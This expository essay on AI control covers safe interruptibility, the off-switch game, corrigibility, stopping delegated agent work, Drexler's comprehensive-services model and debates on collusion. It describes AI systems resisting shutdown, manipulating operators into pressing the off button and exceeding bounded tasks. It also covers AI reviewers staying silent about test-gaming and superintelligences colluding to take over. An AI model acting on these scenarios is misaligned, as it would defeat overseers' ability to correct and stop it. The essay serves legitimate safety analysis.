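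The guarantee requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state, which it can't do if the button always works. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button fail with a probability that shrinks towards zero. In one of their results, the button works with probability $1 - 1/\log(t+1)$ at step $t$, which is about 93% after a million steps. Few operators of dangerous machinery would accept a button that fails one time in 14. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the probability could rise faster.

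They also prove that an ideal learner can be made safely interruptible. This learner learns to act optimally in every deterministic world that a computer could simulate, but no real computer could run it. They offer the result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. It does show that great capability alone doesn't make resistance inevitable.

However, the result assumes that the operator has given the learner a correct reward function, and that the button is part of the learner, not of the world it studies. A superintelligence that could read its own technical documentation would know about the button. Orseau and Armstrong also don't know whether every learning method can be repaired as easily as Sarsa. They name policy search as a doubtful case, and the methods companies use to train language models on rewards are forms of policy search.

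### When one unit's interruption teaches another

A team of safely interruptible learners isn't necessarily safely interruptible. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, Adam's in front of Bob's. Each car earns a reward for arriving quickly and a small penalty for following too closely. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely and accept the small penalty. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, his brakes work, but he can't use them safely because Bob's car is too close.

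Suppose two robots each go to door 0 or door 1, and earn a point if they meet. Left alone, robot B goes to door 0 on 90% of rounds, so robot A does best by going there too. Then the operator interrupts B on half the rounds and sends it to door 1. B now goes to door 0 on 45% of rounds and door 1 on 55%, so A learns to prefer door 1, although nobody has interrupted A. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a similar game to prove that agents learning only about their own actions can fail this way even with Q-learning.

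They give two remedies. One is for each unit to learn the value of the whole team's joint actions. Robot A would then record that meeting at door 0 earns a point, which stays true however often the operator moves B. But ten robots with five actions each have nearly 10 million joint actions, so this quickly becomes impractical as the team grows. The other is to tell the whole team whenever somebody interrupts a unit, and to have every unit discard what it observed at that step.

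Discarding observations can mislead a learner. If an operator stepped in only after accidents, the accidents would disappear from the data and the robots would learn to treat reckless driving as safe. The proof therefore requires interruptions to depend only on the situation and the chosen actions, not on the outcome.

The shared signal is practical to add to a fleet of narrow systems, and it also protects the team from an operator who uses interruptions to train someone else's robot to behave badly. Whether it would help control a superintelligence is much less clear. Safe interruptibility stops a learner from drawing the wrong lesson from past interruptions, but a system that can plan may see a reason to avoid shutdown before anyone has ever used the switch.

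### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models such a planner. A robot is considering an action but isn't sure whether it would benefit a particular person. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's options then have these values:

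- Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a well-informed person is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

A robot that wants the best for the person will therefore leave its switch alone. If $U$ is the action's value to her, the robot gains

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

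by waiting, compared with its next best option. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might help and might also do harm. Being switched off tells the robot that the action would have been a mistake.

The argument depends on the system being uncertain and the person judging well. The table varies both, on the assumption that a fallible person misjudges good and bad actions equally often.

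| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Asking a person who is always right | Asking a person who is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8.5 |

The robot does best to ask even the fallible person when it is 60% confident, but does better to bypass her when it is 95% confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

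Greater capability weakens both assumptions. A superintelligence could learn a great deal about what people want, which would make it more confident, and people would be worse than the system at judging its plans. Bypassing them would benefit them if that confidence were justified, but the off switch is meant for cases in which the system is confident and wrong.

Differences in information can keep a robot from deferring even to a perfectly rational person. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot always defers to a person who is better informed and never to one who is worse informed. Yet telling the person more or the robot less can make the robot defer less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people reason imperfectly, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if the robot is uncertain. The paper therefore warns against building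 AI on models that ignore their own uncertainty.

The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to serve the person, and giving an AI that goal is a large part of alignment. Soares and colleagues point out that an AI's uncertainty doesn't help if it is about the wrong question. Suppose developers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

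### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its developers' attempts to correct it. Programmers can easily make a simple system stop at the press of a button. The difficulty begins when a system can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating the people who might press it or building other agents without buttons. Soares and colleagues want a goal that meets five requirements:

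- The system shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Simply rewarding a system for being shut down doesn't work. Suppose it would earn 10 points from its normal work. If shutdown earns 2 points, the system gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If shutdown earns 20, the system gains by alarming people until they press it.

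In a method called utility indifference, the developer adds a correction that makes both outcomes equally valuable. Let $U_N$ be the normal goal, $U_S$ the goal of shutting down properly, and $a$ the system's first action. If someone presses the button, the system receives $U_S + f(a)$, where

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a].$$

If working earns 10 points and shutting down earns 2, the correction is 8 points. The system now shuts down on command and won't give up any of its normal goal to make a button press more or less likely.

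But it also won't give up anything to make a shutdown go well. Suppose the system is writing software for cranes on a building site, and making the cranes respond to the shutdown command would reduce its score for normal work by 1 point. With the correction, the system's expected score is 10 points without this feature and 9 with it, whether or not anyone presses the button. So it leaves the feature out, and the cranes keep moving after a shutdown.

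The system also behaves as if nobody will press the button, which gives it a stranger incentive to get the button pressed after bad news. Suppose a coin toss earns it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. If the system builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the system values the plan at 10. A system that couldn't reach the button might instead threaten to do damage after bad news so that people would press it.

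Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that nobody had a solution, but two papers from 2025 claim progress. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to alter a goal so that it meets all the requirements except the one on new agents, which an extension covers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that its agents are corrigible in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. For agents that create other agents, it gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation, provided that the learned parts of the system are accurate enough. These results apply to systems with a precisely specified goal, and developers can't yet give a language model such a goal and confirm that the model has it.

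Experiments on current models give mixed evidence about whether they resist shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues warned models partway through a series of questions that asking for the next one would shut them down, and counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) acknowledges that some leading models seem to resist in some situations, but suggests that most of the results from twelve of the models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether such results support predictions about catastrophic resistance, since a model that finishes the questions may simply have given its task priority over an unclear instruction.

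### Stopping work that others have already started

Even a fully obedient orchestrator may leave work running when it stops. Suppose it has asked one agent to email customers, another to start a long-running program and a third to schedule a payment for midnight. If the operator stops the orchestrator at 11 p.m., all three tasks may continue. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that saved instructions and shared memory can keep influencing other agents. It also notes that stopping an agent can trigger new work if a program is set to act when the agent's regular signal ends.

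Developers can design systems to avoid part of this problem. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a coding system in which an agent and all its sub-agents share one abort signal, so a user can halt the whole group at once. Many frameworks give users less control. *Airlock* (2026) reports that A2A, a standard for sending tasks between agents, lets an operator cancel only one task at a time and doesn't guarantee that the cancellation will work. CrewAI, a widely used framework, has no stop command, only limits on time and on the number of steps. Some other frameworks can't interrupt certain tools that are already running.

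If an operator has to cancel 30 tasks separately and each cancellation works 99% of the time, the chance that at least one task continues is $1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26\%$.

*Safe AI Evaluation* recommends a shutdown controller that uses records of who started what to cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and withdraw access. If a service must keep running, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops. An independent program then checks that nothing is still active. Tomašev and colleagues also want operators to track every delegated task and be able to resume work safely if the shutdown was a mistake.

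Stopping everything at once can also be dangerous. Soares and colleagues ask what a system should do if it is shut down while constructing a building. Dropping control of its machinery immediately could endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has built first could keep parts of the system running for days. Operators of warehouse robots face a smaller version of this problem when a robot is holding a heavy rack. Because they know what the robot might be doing, they can decide in advance that it should lower the rack before stopping.

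Operators can keep complete records of a narrow team's work if all its tasks pass through one system. A superintelligence could start unrecorded work, for example by hiring people or renting computers under another name, and operators would then need it to reveal that work.

### What carries upward

| Mechanism | Assumption | Narrow team | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Harm requires this actuator | Usually true | The limit holds, but the system may find another route |
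| Verified interface | Every permitted message is harmless | True for simple commands | Doubtful for ordinary text |
| Reward design | Only the intended work raises the score | Often true, because the units can do little else | Doubtful |
| Human approval | The reviewer can judge the request | Usually true | True only for results that people can check |
| Divided access | Units can't combine their rights | True for single-purpose programs | Depends on whether copies cooperate |
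| Safe interruptibility | Interruptions don't distort learning | Achievable with suitable rules and a shared signal | Not enough for a system that plans around the switch |
| Off switch | The system can't or won't prevent its use | It can't | It must be unwilling |
| Stopping delegated work | Operators know about every task | Achievable, though often neglected | Depends on the system's honesty |

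The table suggests that failures found in weak systems carry over to stronger ones, but successes carry over only if they don't depend on the system being weak. The valve works because of its shape, so its success carries over, though only for that valve. A cart's off switch works because the cart can't interfere with it, so even a million successful shutdowns would be almost no evidence that the switch would work on a system that could.

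Many failures also fit the rule. The circuit that became a radio, the car that learned to keep Adam from braking, and the tasks that kept running after their orchestrator ended didn't depend on anyone's lack of skill. A stronger system would have more ways to produce each of these failures.

Failures caused by incompetence may not carry over, because they may disappear as systems improve. Badly formatted answers, repeated steps and miscoordination are likely examples. An operator who expected all of these failures to persist would spend effort on problems that better models solve anyway. But some incompetence protects people. Agents that can't coordinate can't conspire effectively, and a model that reveals its cheating in its written reasoning is easier to catch.

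To tell these cases apart, researchers can measure how often a failure occurs in increasingly capable models. If it becomes rarer, incompetence is a likely cause, though developers may have trained the failure away or the models may have become better at hiding it. For example, the ethics gap between Claude teams and single agents mostly narrowed with a newer model, but the scores alone don't show why.

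A failure can also carry over from narrow teams to superintelligence without becoming a catastrophe. Carlsmith notes that flawed training might produce an AI that lies or cheats on its tasks but wouldn't necessarily try to take over the world given the chance.

As AI systems become more capable, it becomes harder to confirm that safety measures have worked. Carlsmith points out that a more capable system has dangerous options in more situations, so developers can safely test it in fewer. A superintelligence good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at all, and one good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on most computers. He adds that a superintelligence only needs to behave well in the situations it will actually meet. Physical limits and narrow interfaces can help even if it could eventually get around them, because they reduce the number of dangerous situations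 in which safety depends on its motives.

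## Whether narrow services can replace a general superintelligence

Operators would avoid many of these difficulties if they never had to put superhuman abilities and long-term goals into one system. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that they don't have to. He thinks a large collection of AI systems with limited jobs could do everything people want from a superintelligence, and he calls this model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

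### General ability without a general agent

An AI service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources. A translation system, for example, receives a text, returns a translation and stops. It may draw on extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to choose the right words, but acquiring a second data centre or preventing its own shutdown would not help it do this task. Drexler expects that training systems for both quality and low resource use will remove any tendency to do such things.

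Developing a new service is also a service in this model. The argument has three steps:

1. As AI advances, people will be able to automate every human task, a piece at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. People will therefore be able to automate AI research too.

The first step is an assumption that most people who worry about superintelligence share. When a customer asks for something new, one system interprets the request, others propose designs, and others train, test and monitor the product. The finished product can't develop anything itself. A better training method improves every later product, so progress can accelerate without any system rewriting itself.

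In a well-known thought experiment, someone tells a superintelligence to cure cancer without harming anyone. It might still steal resources or kidnap people for its experiments, because its instructions don't rule this out. Drexler replies that nobody needs to hand over medical research as a single task. Separate systems could model cells, plan experiments and compare proposals, while people decide on budgets and clinical trials, as the law already requires. Each system would need instructions for its own job, but nobody would have to write a complete definition of human welfare.

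### When many services act as one

Dividing the work among these services would achieve little if together they behaved like one agent with its own goal. Drexler found that people discussing AI safety often assumed they would, but he considers the case for this extremely weak.

The assumption draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which gives each outcome a number. But a group of consistent agents need not be consistent. Suppose three services rank three plans for a power grid and choose between any two by majority vote:

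| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

The group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by two votes to one. A utility function for the group would have to satisfy $U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A)$, which is impossible. Drexler adds that a customer can consult one service without giving its competitor access to the exchange, or have one service criticise another's work, neither of which is possible with the parts of a single agent.

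However, this shows only that a system of services *need not* act as one agent, and some do. If the units of a team share one reward and instantly share all their observations, their actions $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ amount to one action by a single agent that maximises the same reward. The shared goal and free communication that help a narrow team coordinate therefore also make it more like a single agent.

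Selection can also produce goal-like behaviour that nobody planned. Suppose 1% of the copies of a record-keeping program save files in a format that no other program can read, which makes them hard to replace. If the number of these copies grows 5% a week relative to the rest, they will make up 57% of all copies after 100 weeks. The population as a whole becomes difficult to switch off, even though each copy only completes its current task.

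Drexler accepts that such pressures are a real concern and that no sharp line separates agents from other systems. He compares the result to a tropism, like a plant's growth towards light. The world economy tends to preserve itself, gather resources and improve its technology, although it has no will. This is a fair description, but an economy can be as hard to redirect as an agent. His argument therefore refutes the claim that services must merge into one agent, but it can't assure the operators of a particular system that their services won't merge.

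### Ngo's dilemma

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, summed up his objections as a dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He still found it plausible that services would replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI.

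Deadlines protect people less as services become more capable. Ngo asked whether a service with a limited goal would seize extra resources if they helped it reach that goal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who knew Drexler's report well, answered that it would, but hoped that a short deadline would leave it no way to use them. A translation service with one hour to finish can't build a data centre, but a much more capable one might break into an existing data centre within minutes. Charging a service for the resources it uses has a similar weakness, because it may never be charged for those it steals.

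One of Ngo's reasons for thinking that weak services would be hard to combine is that some tasks don't divide well. While writing his essay, he had to keep updating an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Experiments by Kim and colleagues partly support him, since teams did badly at planning in Minecraft but well at financial analysis. Those teams consisted of general models, so the results show how dividing a task affects performance, not how well specialised systems would have done.

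Ngo objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does, though not to modules as such. In his view, people don't know enough about good ways of thinking to design them, so systems that learn their own internal divisions will outcompete those designed by people. If those learned divisions also counted as services, so would each lobe of the human brain, and a combination of such "services" could be as dangerous as any other agent.

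He points to the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train one system to turn raw inputs into final results without designing the intermediate steps. Shah agreed that this had greatly improved computer vision, language processing and robotics. Drexler replies that these were single tasks, while a general system must be trained for many different ends. For example, a self-driving system trained only on roads would rarely see children chasing balls, but it could learn more about them from a component that had also been trained on playgrounds.

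Shah took a position between the two. He expected modular services to come first and cope better with unfamiliar situations, but he thought that an integrated system would eventually outperform them on any particular task, given enough data and computing power. He also thought that an integrated system might still work only on bounded tasks. An AI system can therefore be opaque and general without pursuing long-term goals, a possibility that is easy to miss when comparing only transparent services with a dangerous agent.

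People also use many of the same mental abilities for different jobs. Ngo argues that if a legal service and a medical service both need to read, reason and plan, building one system for both will be more efficient. Such a system could also learn new jobs quickly, without retraining. Drexler answers that services can share components where this helps, and that learning organic chemistry, for example, gives little direct help with ancient Greek.

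### Who coordinates the services?

Someone also has to choose which services to use and combine their results. Ngo thinks an "overseer" service able to do this for any task would need superhuman planning and broad knowledge of the world. It might also have to work over very long periods to carry out complex plans. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue it. The patchwork AGI example suggests that the overseer is the right service to examine for danger, because most of the network's breadth in that example comes from the agent that assigns the work.

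Drexler would divide the overseer's job as well. Some systems would propose plans, others would look for flaws, people would choose among the plans, and other systems would carry out the chosen plan and report problems. Shah favoured the same approach and added that operators could monitor which services the overseer used for each task and limit what information each service received. This would make the overseer easier to control, but Ngo would still ask whether several systems can plan as well as one. If planning is more like playing Minecraft than doing financial analysis, dividing it will be inefficient.

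Competition may also push people out of decision-making. Drexler expects this mainly for tactical decisions, such as launching a defensive missile, where a few seconds matter. There is more time for strategic decisions. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly. People can even approve a fast response in advance. American nuclear strategy, for example, includes plans for an immediate counterstrike, but officials have revised that strategy over decades.

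Ngo is less optimistic, because a company has no reason to keep paying a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice. It might instead combine its AI services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. Drexler's report describes a learning system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. Such a system could bet that share prices will fall and then crash a power grid.

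Shah thought that human executives could stay without slowing their companies much. He compared them to a driver who follows almost every instruction from a map application but checks that it isn't leading onto a closed road. Ngo replied that such an executive would be more like a board of directors, ready to stop the AI while it ran the company. This safeguard depends on the executive recognising problems in time, which may be harder than recognising a closed road because a flaw in a ten-year strategy may not be apparent until the company has followed it for most of that time.

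### The argument that safe systems are too weak to protect anyone

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin* that even perfectly safe services wouldn't stop a competitor from building something dangerous. He expects that about two years after one developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the first developer builds only safe products, he expects one of the others to build the dangerous AI eventually.

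He concludes that somebody has to use AI for a "pivotal" act, one that prevents everyone else from building a catastrophic system. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He doesn't recommend this and uses it only to indicate roughly how much power such an act would take. He then argues that no weak AI could do it:

- The people to be stopped don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people trying to stop them.
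- If people could solve the problem unaided, they could do so now, without waiting for AI.
- They therefore need a system that can work out things they could not.
- A system that strong isn't safe merely because of its limits. It is safe only if its builders have successfully designed it not to do harm.

This objection is strong against anyone who offers one harmless product as a complete solution. It is less convincing as a proof that no safe system could ever help enough, because it rests partly on the fact that nobody has yet named a suitable act, and because one "weak" system can be far stronger than another in a particular field. For example, a program could be superhuman at proving software free of security holes and unable to do anything else. But secure software alone wouldn't keep a competitor from training a dangerous model, so Yudkowsky could fairly ask what else the plan includes.

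### Building defences first

Drexler rejects the assumption that a safe system has to be weak. In his model, services reach superhuman ability in every field, and people have them before anyone builds a superintelligent agent. They can then use the services to prepare:

1. AI systems invent attacks and defences and test them against each other in simulations. The simulations make the attackers' methods work unrealistically well, but give the defenders far greater resources, as they would have in reality.
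2. People build the winning defences in advance, with plenty to spare.
3. They watch for anyone acquiring the physical means to attack.
4. They use the defences to block threats as these appear.

An agent that appeared later would be extremely capable by today's standards but might have no decisive advantage. Bostrom says that an AI has a "superpower" only if its ability in some area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. If defenders already have superhuman security services, for instance, a new agent with similar skills doesn't have a hacking superpower. Drexler points out that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of their security, and argues that defenders wouldn't have to solve alignment for a general agent first.

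The plan depends on helpful services arriving before harmful ones. The harmful ones could easily come first, because designing a virus may take only narrow technical skill, while helping hostile governments reach an agreement probably takes broad judgement. Drexler concedes that services would also make dangerous agents easier to build, and he expects someone to build one unless others prevent it.

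Prevention on this scale would require governments to cooperate. Ngo says this is hard and that people are generally bad at it. He argues that if unified agents are ten times as dangerous as services, they are the greater threat whenever the chance that somebody eventually builds them exceeds 10%. Drexler mostly sets the politics aside, though worldwide surveillance raises the question of who controls it.

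In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026), Drexler argues that if AI could multiply the world's resources a thousandfold, rivals would gain much more from reaching that point safely than from taking a larger share. He assumes that the value of resources grows with their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same. If two countries each have half of today's resources and share the new wealth equally, each gains $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. A country that wins a race and ends up with 90% of the total gains $\ln 1800 \approx 7.5$. If the loser gains nothing, racing is worthwhile only for a country with at least a $6.9/7.5 \approx 92\%$ chance of winning.

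Governments may race out of fear as well as greed, and this calculation leaves out fear. Drexler accepts that abundance doesn't provide security. He proposes that rivals reveal enough to show they aren't preparing an attack, while protecting their other secrets, and that they build weapons and barriers useful only for defence. He doesn't expect them to agree now, but analysts could quietly work out the details so that leaders have a plan ready if they change course under pressure. The proposal is reasonable, but it can work only if that pressure comes while there is still time to build the defences.

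### How the predictions have held up

In 2019, a typical AI product was a model trained for one job, such as translating text or recognising images. Developers now train foundation models once on a wide range of data and then adapt them to many jobs. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the CAIS report, Barnett finds that the report neglected this possibility. The report gave him the impression, perhaps against Drexler's intention, that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy.

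*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* also credits Drexler with predicting millions of AI systems instead of one huge system acting as a unit. Barnett thinks the core of the model may be sound and only needs an update. One critic replied that millions of copies of a few models aren't the varied collection Drexler described, since the copies have the same memories and largely the same values. Barnett answered that GPT-4, then the leading model, was still a bounded service and didn't plot with its copies.

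Drexler himself conceded some points after GPT-4 appeared. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but now a single technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. In 2019 he had argued that combining all these abilities in one system would add complexity for no benefit, and he acknowledged that language models significantly weakened this argument. They were also a sign that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He added that developers can very easily give a general model a specialised role, so generality can make specialisation easier.

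| Prediction | Whose | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many AI systems in many roles, not one acting as a unit | Drexler | Largely right, though many are copies of a few models |
| Broad abilities come from combining specialised components | Drexler | Mostly wrong for work with language |
| One system for jobs that need the same abilities | Ngo | Right |
| AI research automated in pieces, with people setting the aims | Drexler | Largely right so far |
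| Little reason to build general agents | Drexler | Doubtful, since companies compete to build them |
| Companies hand their strategy over to AI | Ngo | Not generally so far |

Developers now give general models narrow roles and organise them with an orchestrator, which partly supports both men's views. Drexler writes that systems with several components have become dominant and that "agentic" workflows mostly organise bounded tasks. His evidence is a February 2024 post by Berkeley AI Research, which observed that leading results increasingly came from such systems. The post supports his view of how developers organise AI, but it doesn't show that the components are specialised, because a workflow made of ten copies of one model is also a system with several components.

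This arrangement also places developers on the first side of Ngo's dilemma. Their services are powerful, so they have to make each one safe. Drexler says that bounded tasks don't give a system reasons to pursue power or self-preservation. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had a bounded task. The attack shows that a general model can go far outside the job its operators gave it, though it doesn't show that the agents were pursuing power.

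### Where specialised systems still compete

Specialised systems remain hard to beat at some tasks. Examples include Stockfish and AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which Yudkowsky himself mentions. Both have inputs and outputs of a fixed form, and their developers could check results against clear answers, such as a won game or a protein's measured shape. General language models can now translate, although translation also looked like a task for specialised systems in 2019. They can probably do so because good translation depends on knowing about the world, as Drexler had said it would.

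These examples are too few to show how much of the economy specialised systems could serve. They suggest that these systems compete best where a job needs little outside knowledge and developers can score the results cheaply. Specialised systems may also compete on price elsewhere, because a small model that does one job well enough can be cheaper than a leading general one. But many developers now make a specialised model by training a general one further, which can make its work better and more reliable without necessarily removing its earlier abilities.

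Specialised systems are poorly suited to the planning and coordination that worry Ngo most, because these tasks need broad knowledge and often have no clear measure of success. A company could use narrow programs for much of its technical work and still depend on a general model to direct them.

Events have not followed the order that Drexler's defence plan requires either. In 2026, general agents could attack a company before anyone had built the defences he describes. Those agents were far from superintelligent, so people could still build the defences before much stronger agents appear. They would probably have to use general models in bounded roles, and those models would need to be trustworthy enough to design defences against their own successors.

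## Whether many strong systems would work together against their controllers

Operators who can't confirm that a general model is trustworthy could have other models check it. This protects them only if the checkers report what they find. AI systems collude when they cooperate against the interests of those who oversee them. If strong systems reliably colluded, adding more of them as guards would not protect the operators.

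### When a shared goal removes a safeguard

A team of narrow AI systems is easier to control when they share a goal, because no system gains by getting in another's way. But a shared goal can also mean that none gains by exposing another. Suppose a company trains two agents, a programmer and a reviewer, and gives both 10 points whenever their software passes its tests. If the programmer finds a way to pass without fixing the software, both agents get the 10 points as long as the reviewer keeps quiet, and nothing if it reports the trick.

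Collusion is hardly a concern when the reviewer is a simple machine. A scanner programmed to flag wrongly labelled parcels flags them all, because it can't consider what would happen if it didn't. A general model may work out that staying silent is to its advantage. It and the system it reviews would then be what Hammond and colleagues call jointly misaligned.

The company could reward the reviewer separately, for example with 5 points for every confirmed fault. The reviewer would then have a reason to report faults but also to exaggerate them, and the programmer would have a reason to hide its work. Operators who want units to check each other therefore have to give up some of the cooperation that makes a team efficient.

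### Drexler's case that operators can prevent collusion

Drexler has held for decades that people can get reliable answers from AI systems they don't trust. He published the idea in his 2019 report on Comprehensive AI Services and repeats it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which includes comments from 2025. He assumes that each system might be deceptive and lists conditions that would make joint deception a losing strategy, even for a selfish superintelligence.

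| Feature of the group | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Size | There are few systems | There are many |
| Effect of a refusal | The others can carry on | The whole scheme fails |
| Similarity | Systems share histories and goals | Histories differ and goals conflict |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Information flows through a few limited channels |
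| Interaction | Systems meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each makes one decision and sees little |
| Knowledge | Every system knows all this | Systems know little about their situation |

Human cartels show why repeated interaction matters. Petrol station owners can keep prices high without a written agreement because each sees the others' prices and can punish a discount the next day. An AI system that answers one question and remembers nothing cannot later punish another system for failing to cooperate.

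Drexler thinks developers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions in the right-hand column. Competing proposals and varied critics improve the quality of answers, and a model that doesn't change between questions gives more stable results. Digital systems also allow checks that are impossible with people. An operator can save a system's state and restart it from that point many times, varying the question each time, so the system can't build on what it learned in earlier trials.

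Many people had dismissed groups of strong systems because they thought such systems would inevitably collude. Drexler aims only to refute that claim, and one workable design is enough to do so. Christiano had remarked in 2015 that the case for inevitable collusion rested on many unstated assumptions, and seven years later Drexler had still not seen anyone spell them out. He is right that the claim is a poor reason to abandon the approach. But operators need to know that their own group won't collude, and the existence of some safe design doesn't establish that.

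### Yudkowsky's reply

In an online exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky imagined 20 entities much smarter than people, all of which would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. He thinks it is hubris to expect that people could get them to betray each other anyway.

He also sketched how they might cooperate. Each system would simulate a range of minds that the others might have, estimate how likely those minds are to cooperate, and join in if the estimate was high enough. These systems might not need to signal at all, unlike Witsenhausen's robots, which had to signal through their actions. If so, limits on communication would be much less useful than Drexler hopes.

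A simple example shows how confident each system would have to be. Suppose honest work is worth 10 to a system, successful collusion is worth 100, and failed collusion is worth nothing because the operators shut everything down. Colluding pays if the chance of success is above 10%. With one partner, a system needs to be only 10% sure that the partner will join. With 19 partners who decide independently and must all join, it needs a probability $q$ for each partner such that

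$$q^{19} > 0.1, \quad\text{so}\quad q > 0.1^{1/19} \approx 0.89.$$

The large groups of AI systems that Drexler proposes therefore make collusion harder, but systems that predict each other very well might still collude. Drexler answers that such systems would also predict that critics unlike themselves would be present and that deception would be risky.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have proved that strong systems would work together against their controllers. He accepts that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would betray one another, but doubts that developers could find it with today's training methods. He also accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asks, as he does of all weak systems, how they would stop somebody else from building a dangerous one.

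Yudkowsky's other objection is that a system that looks for deception must reason about other minds and how they deceive. He would prefer a single system that works only on one engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if it starts to reason about minds at all, although he expects that plan to fail too. This is a drawback of AI guards, but language models already learn a great deal about deception from their training text, so avoiding guards would not keep that knowledge from them.

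### Are their interests strictly opposed?

Yudkowsky conceded that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other. Another participant argued that this case is common, because if two AIs each want to rebuild the universe in their own way, only one can succeed, so any alliance between them is temporary.

A third participant pointed out that the AIs' interests aren't necessarily strictly opposed, even if only one of them can win. Suppose each AI values controlling everything itself at 1 and any other outcome at 0.

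| Outcome | Value to AI 1 | Value to AI 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 takes control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI 2 takes control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People shut both down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is lower in the last row, so both AIs would like to avoid that outcome. If they defeat the humans together and then toss a coin for control, each has an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0 if they are shut down. This reason to ally disappears only if each AI hates the other's victory as much as it wants its own. If winning is then worth 1, losing −1 and shutdown 0, the coin toss has an expected value of 0, the same as shutdown.

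The second participant replied that he had never assumed a contest between AIs and humans. As long as people have some power, he argued, an AI might equally well ally with them against the other AI, and AIs that partly share human values would be natural partners. Yudkowsky answered that people can't predict an AI well enough to know that it would keep such a bargain. If they could, he said, they could make the bargain with one AI and wouldn't need several. He added that a war between the AIs after a takeover would come too late to help anybody.

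Two chess engines playing each other have strictly opposed interests, since one's win is the other's loss and neither has goals outside the game. Operators could try to copy this arrangement by rewarding one system for every fault it finds in another's work. The two would be opponents within that task, but if both also had a goal outside it, such as staying in operation, they would have something to bargain over. Making strong systems into opponents therefore requires knowing their goals, which current training can't guarantee.

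### Large groups and pairs

One participant found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups, but agreed with Yudkowsky about pairs left to play freely, as in debate. He expects collusion in such pairs to become almost certain as the players approach superintelligence. The example above supports this distinction, because a system with one partner needs much less confidence than one with 19.

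He also suggested using AI in a way that makes collusion harmless. A conventional program could search for the best design and check every step itself, while AI systems only suggest where to look first. If all their suggestions were bad, the search would take longer, but the answer would still be correct. This works only for problems where such a program can check the steps.

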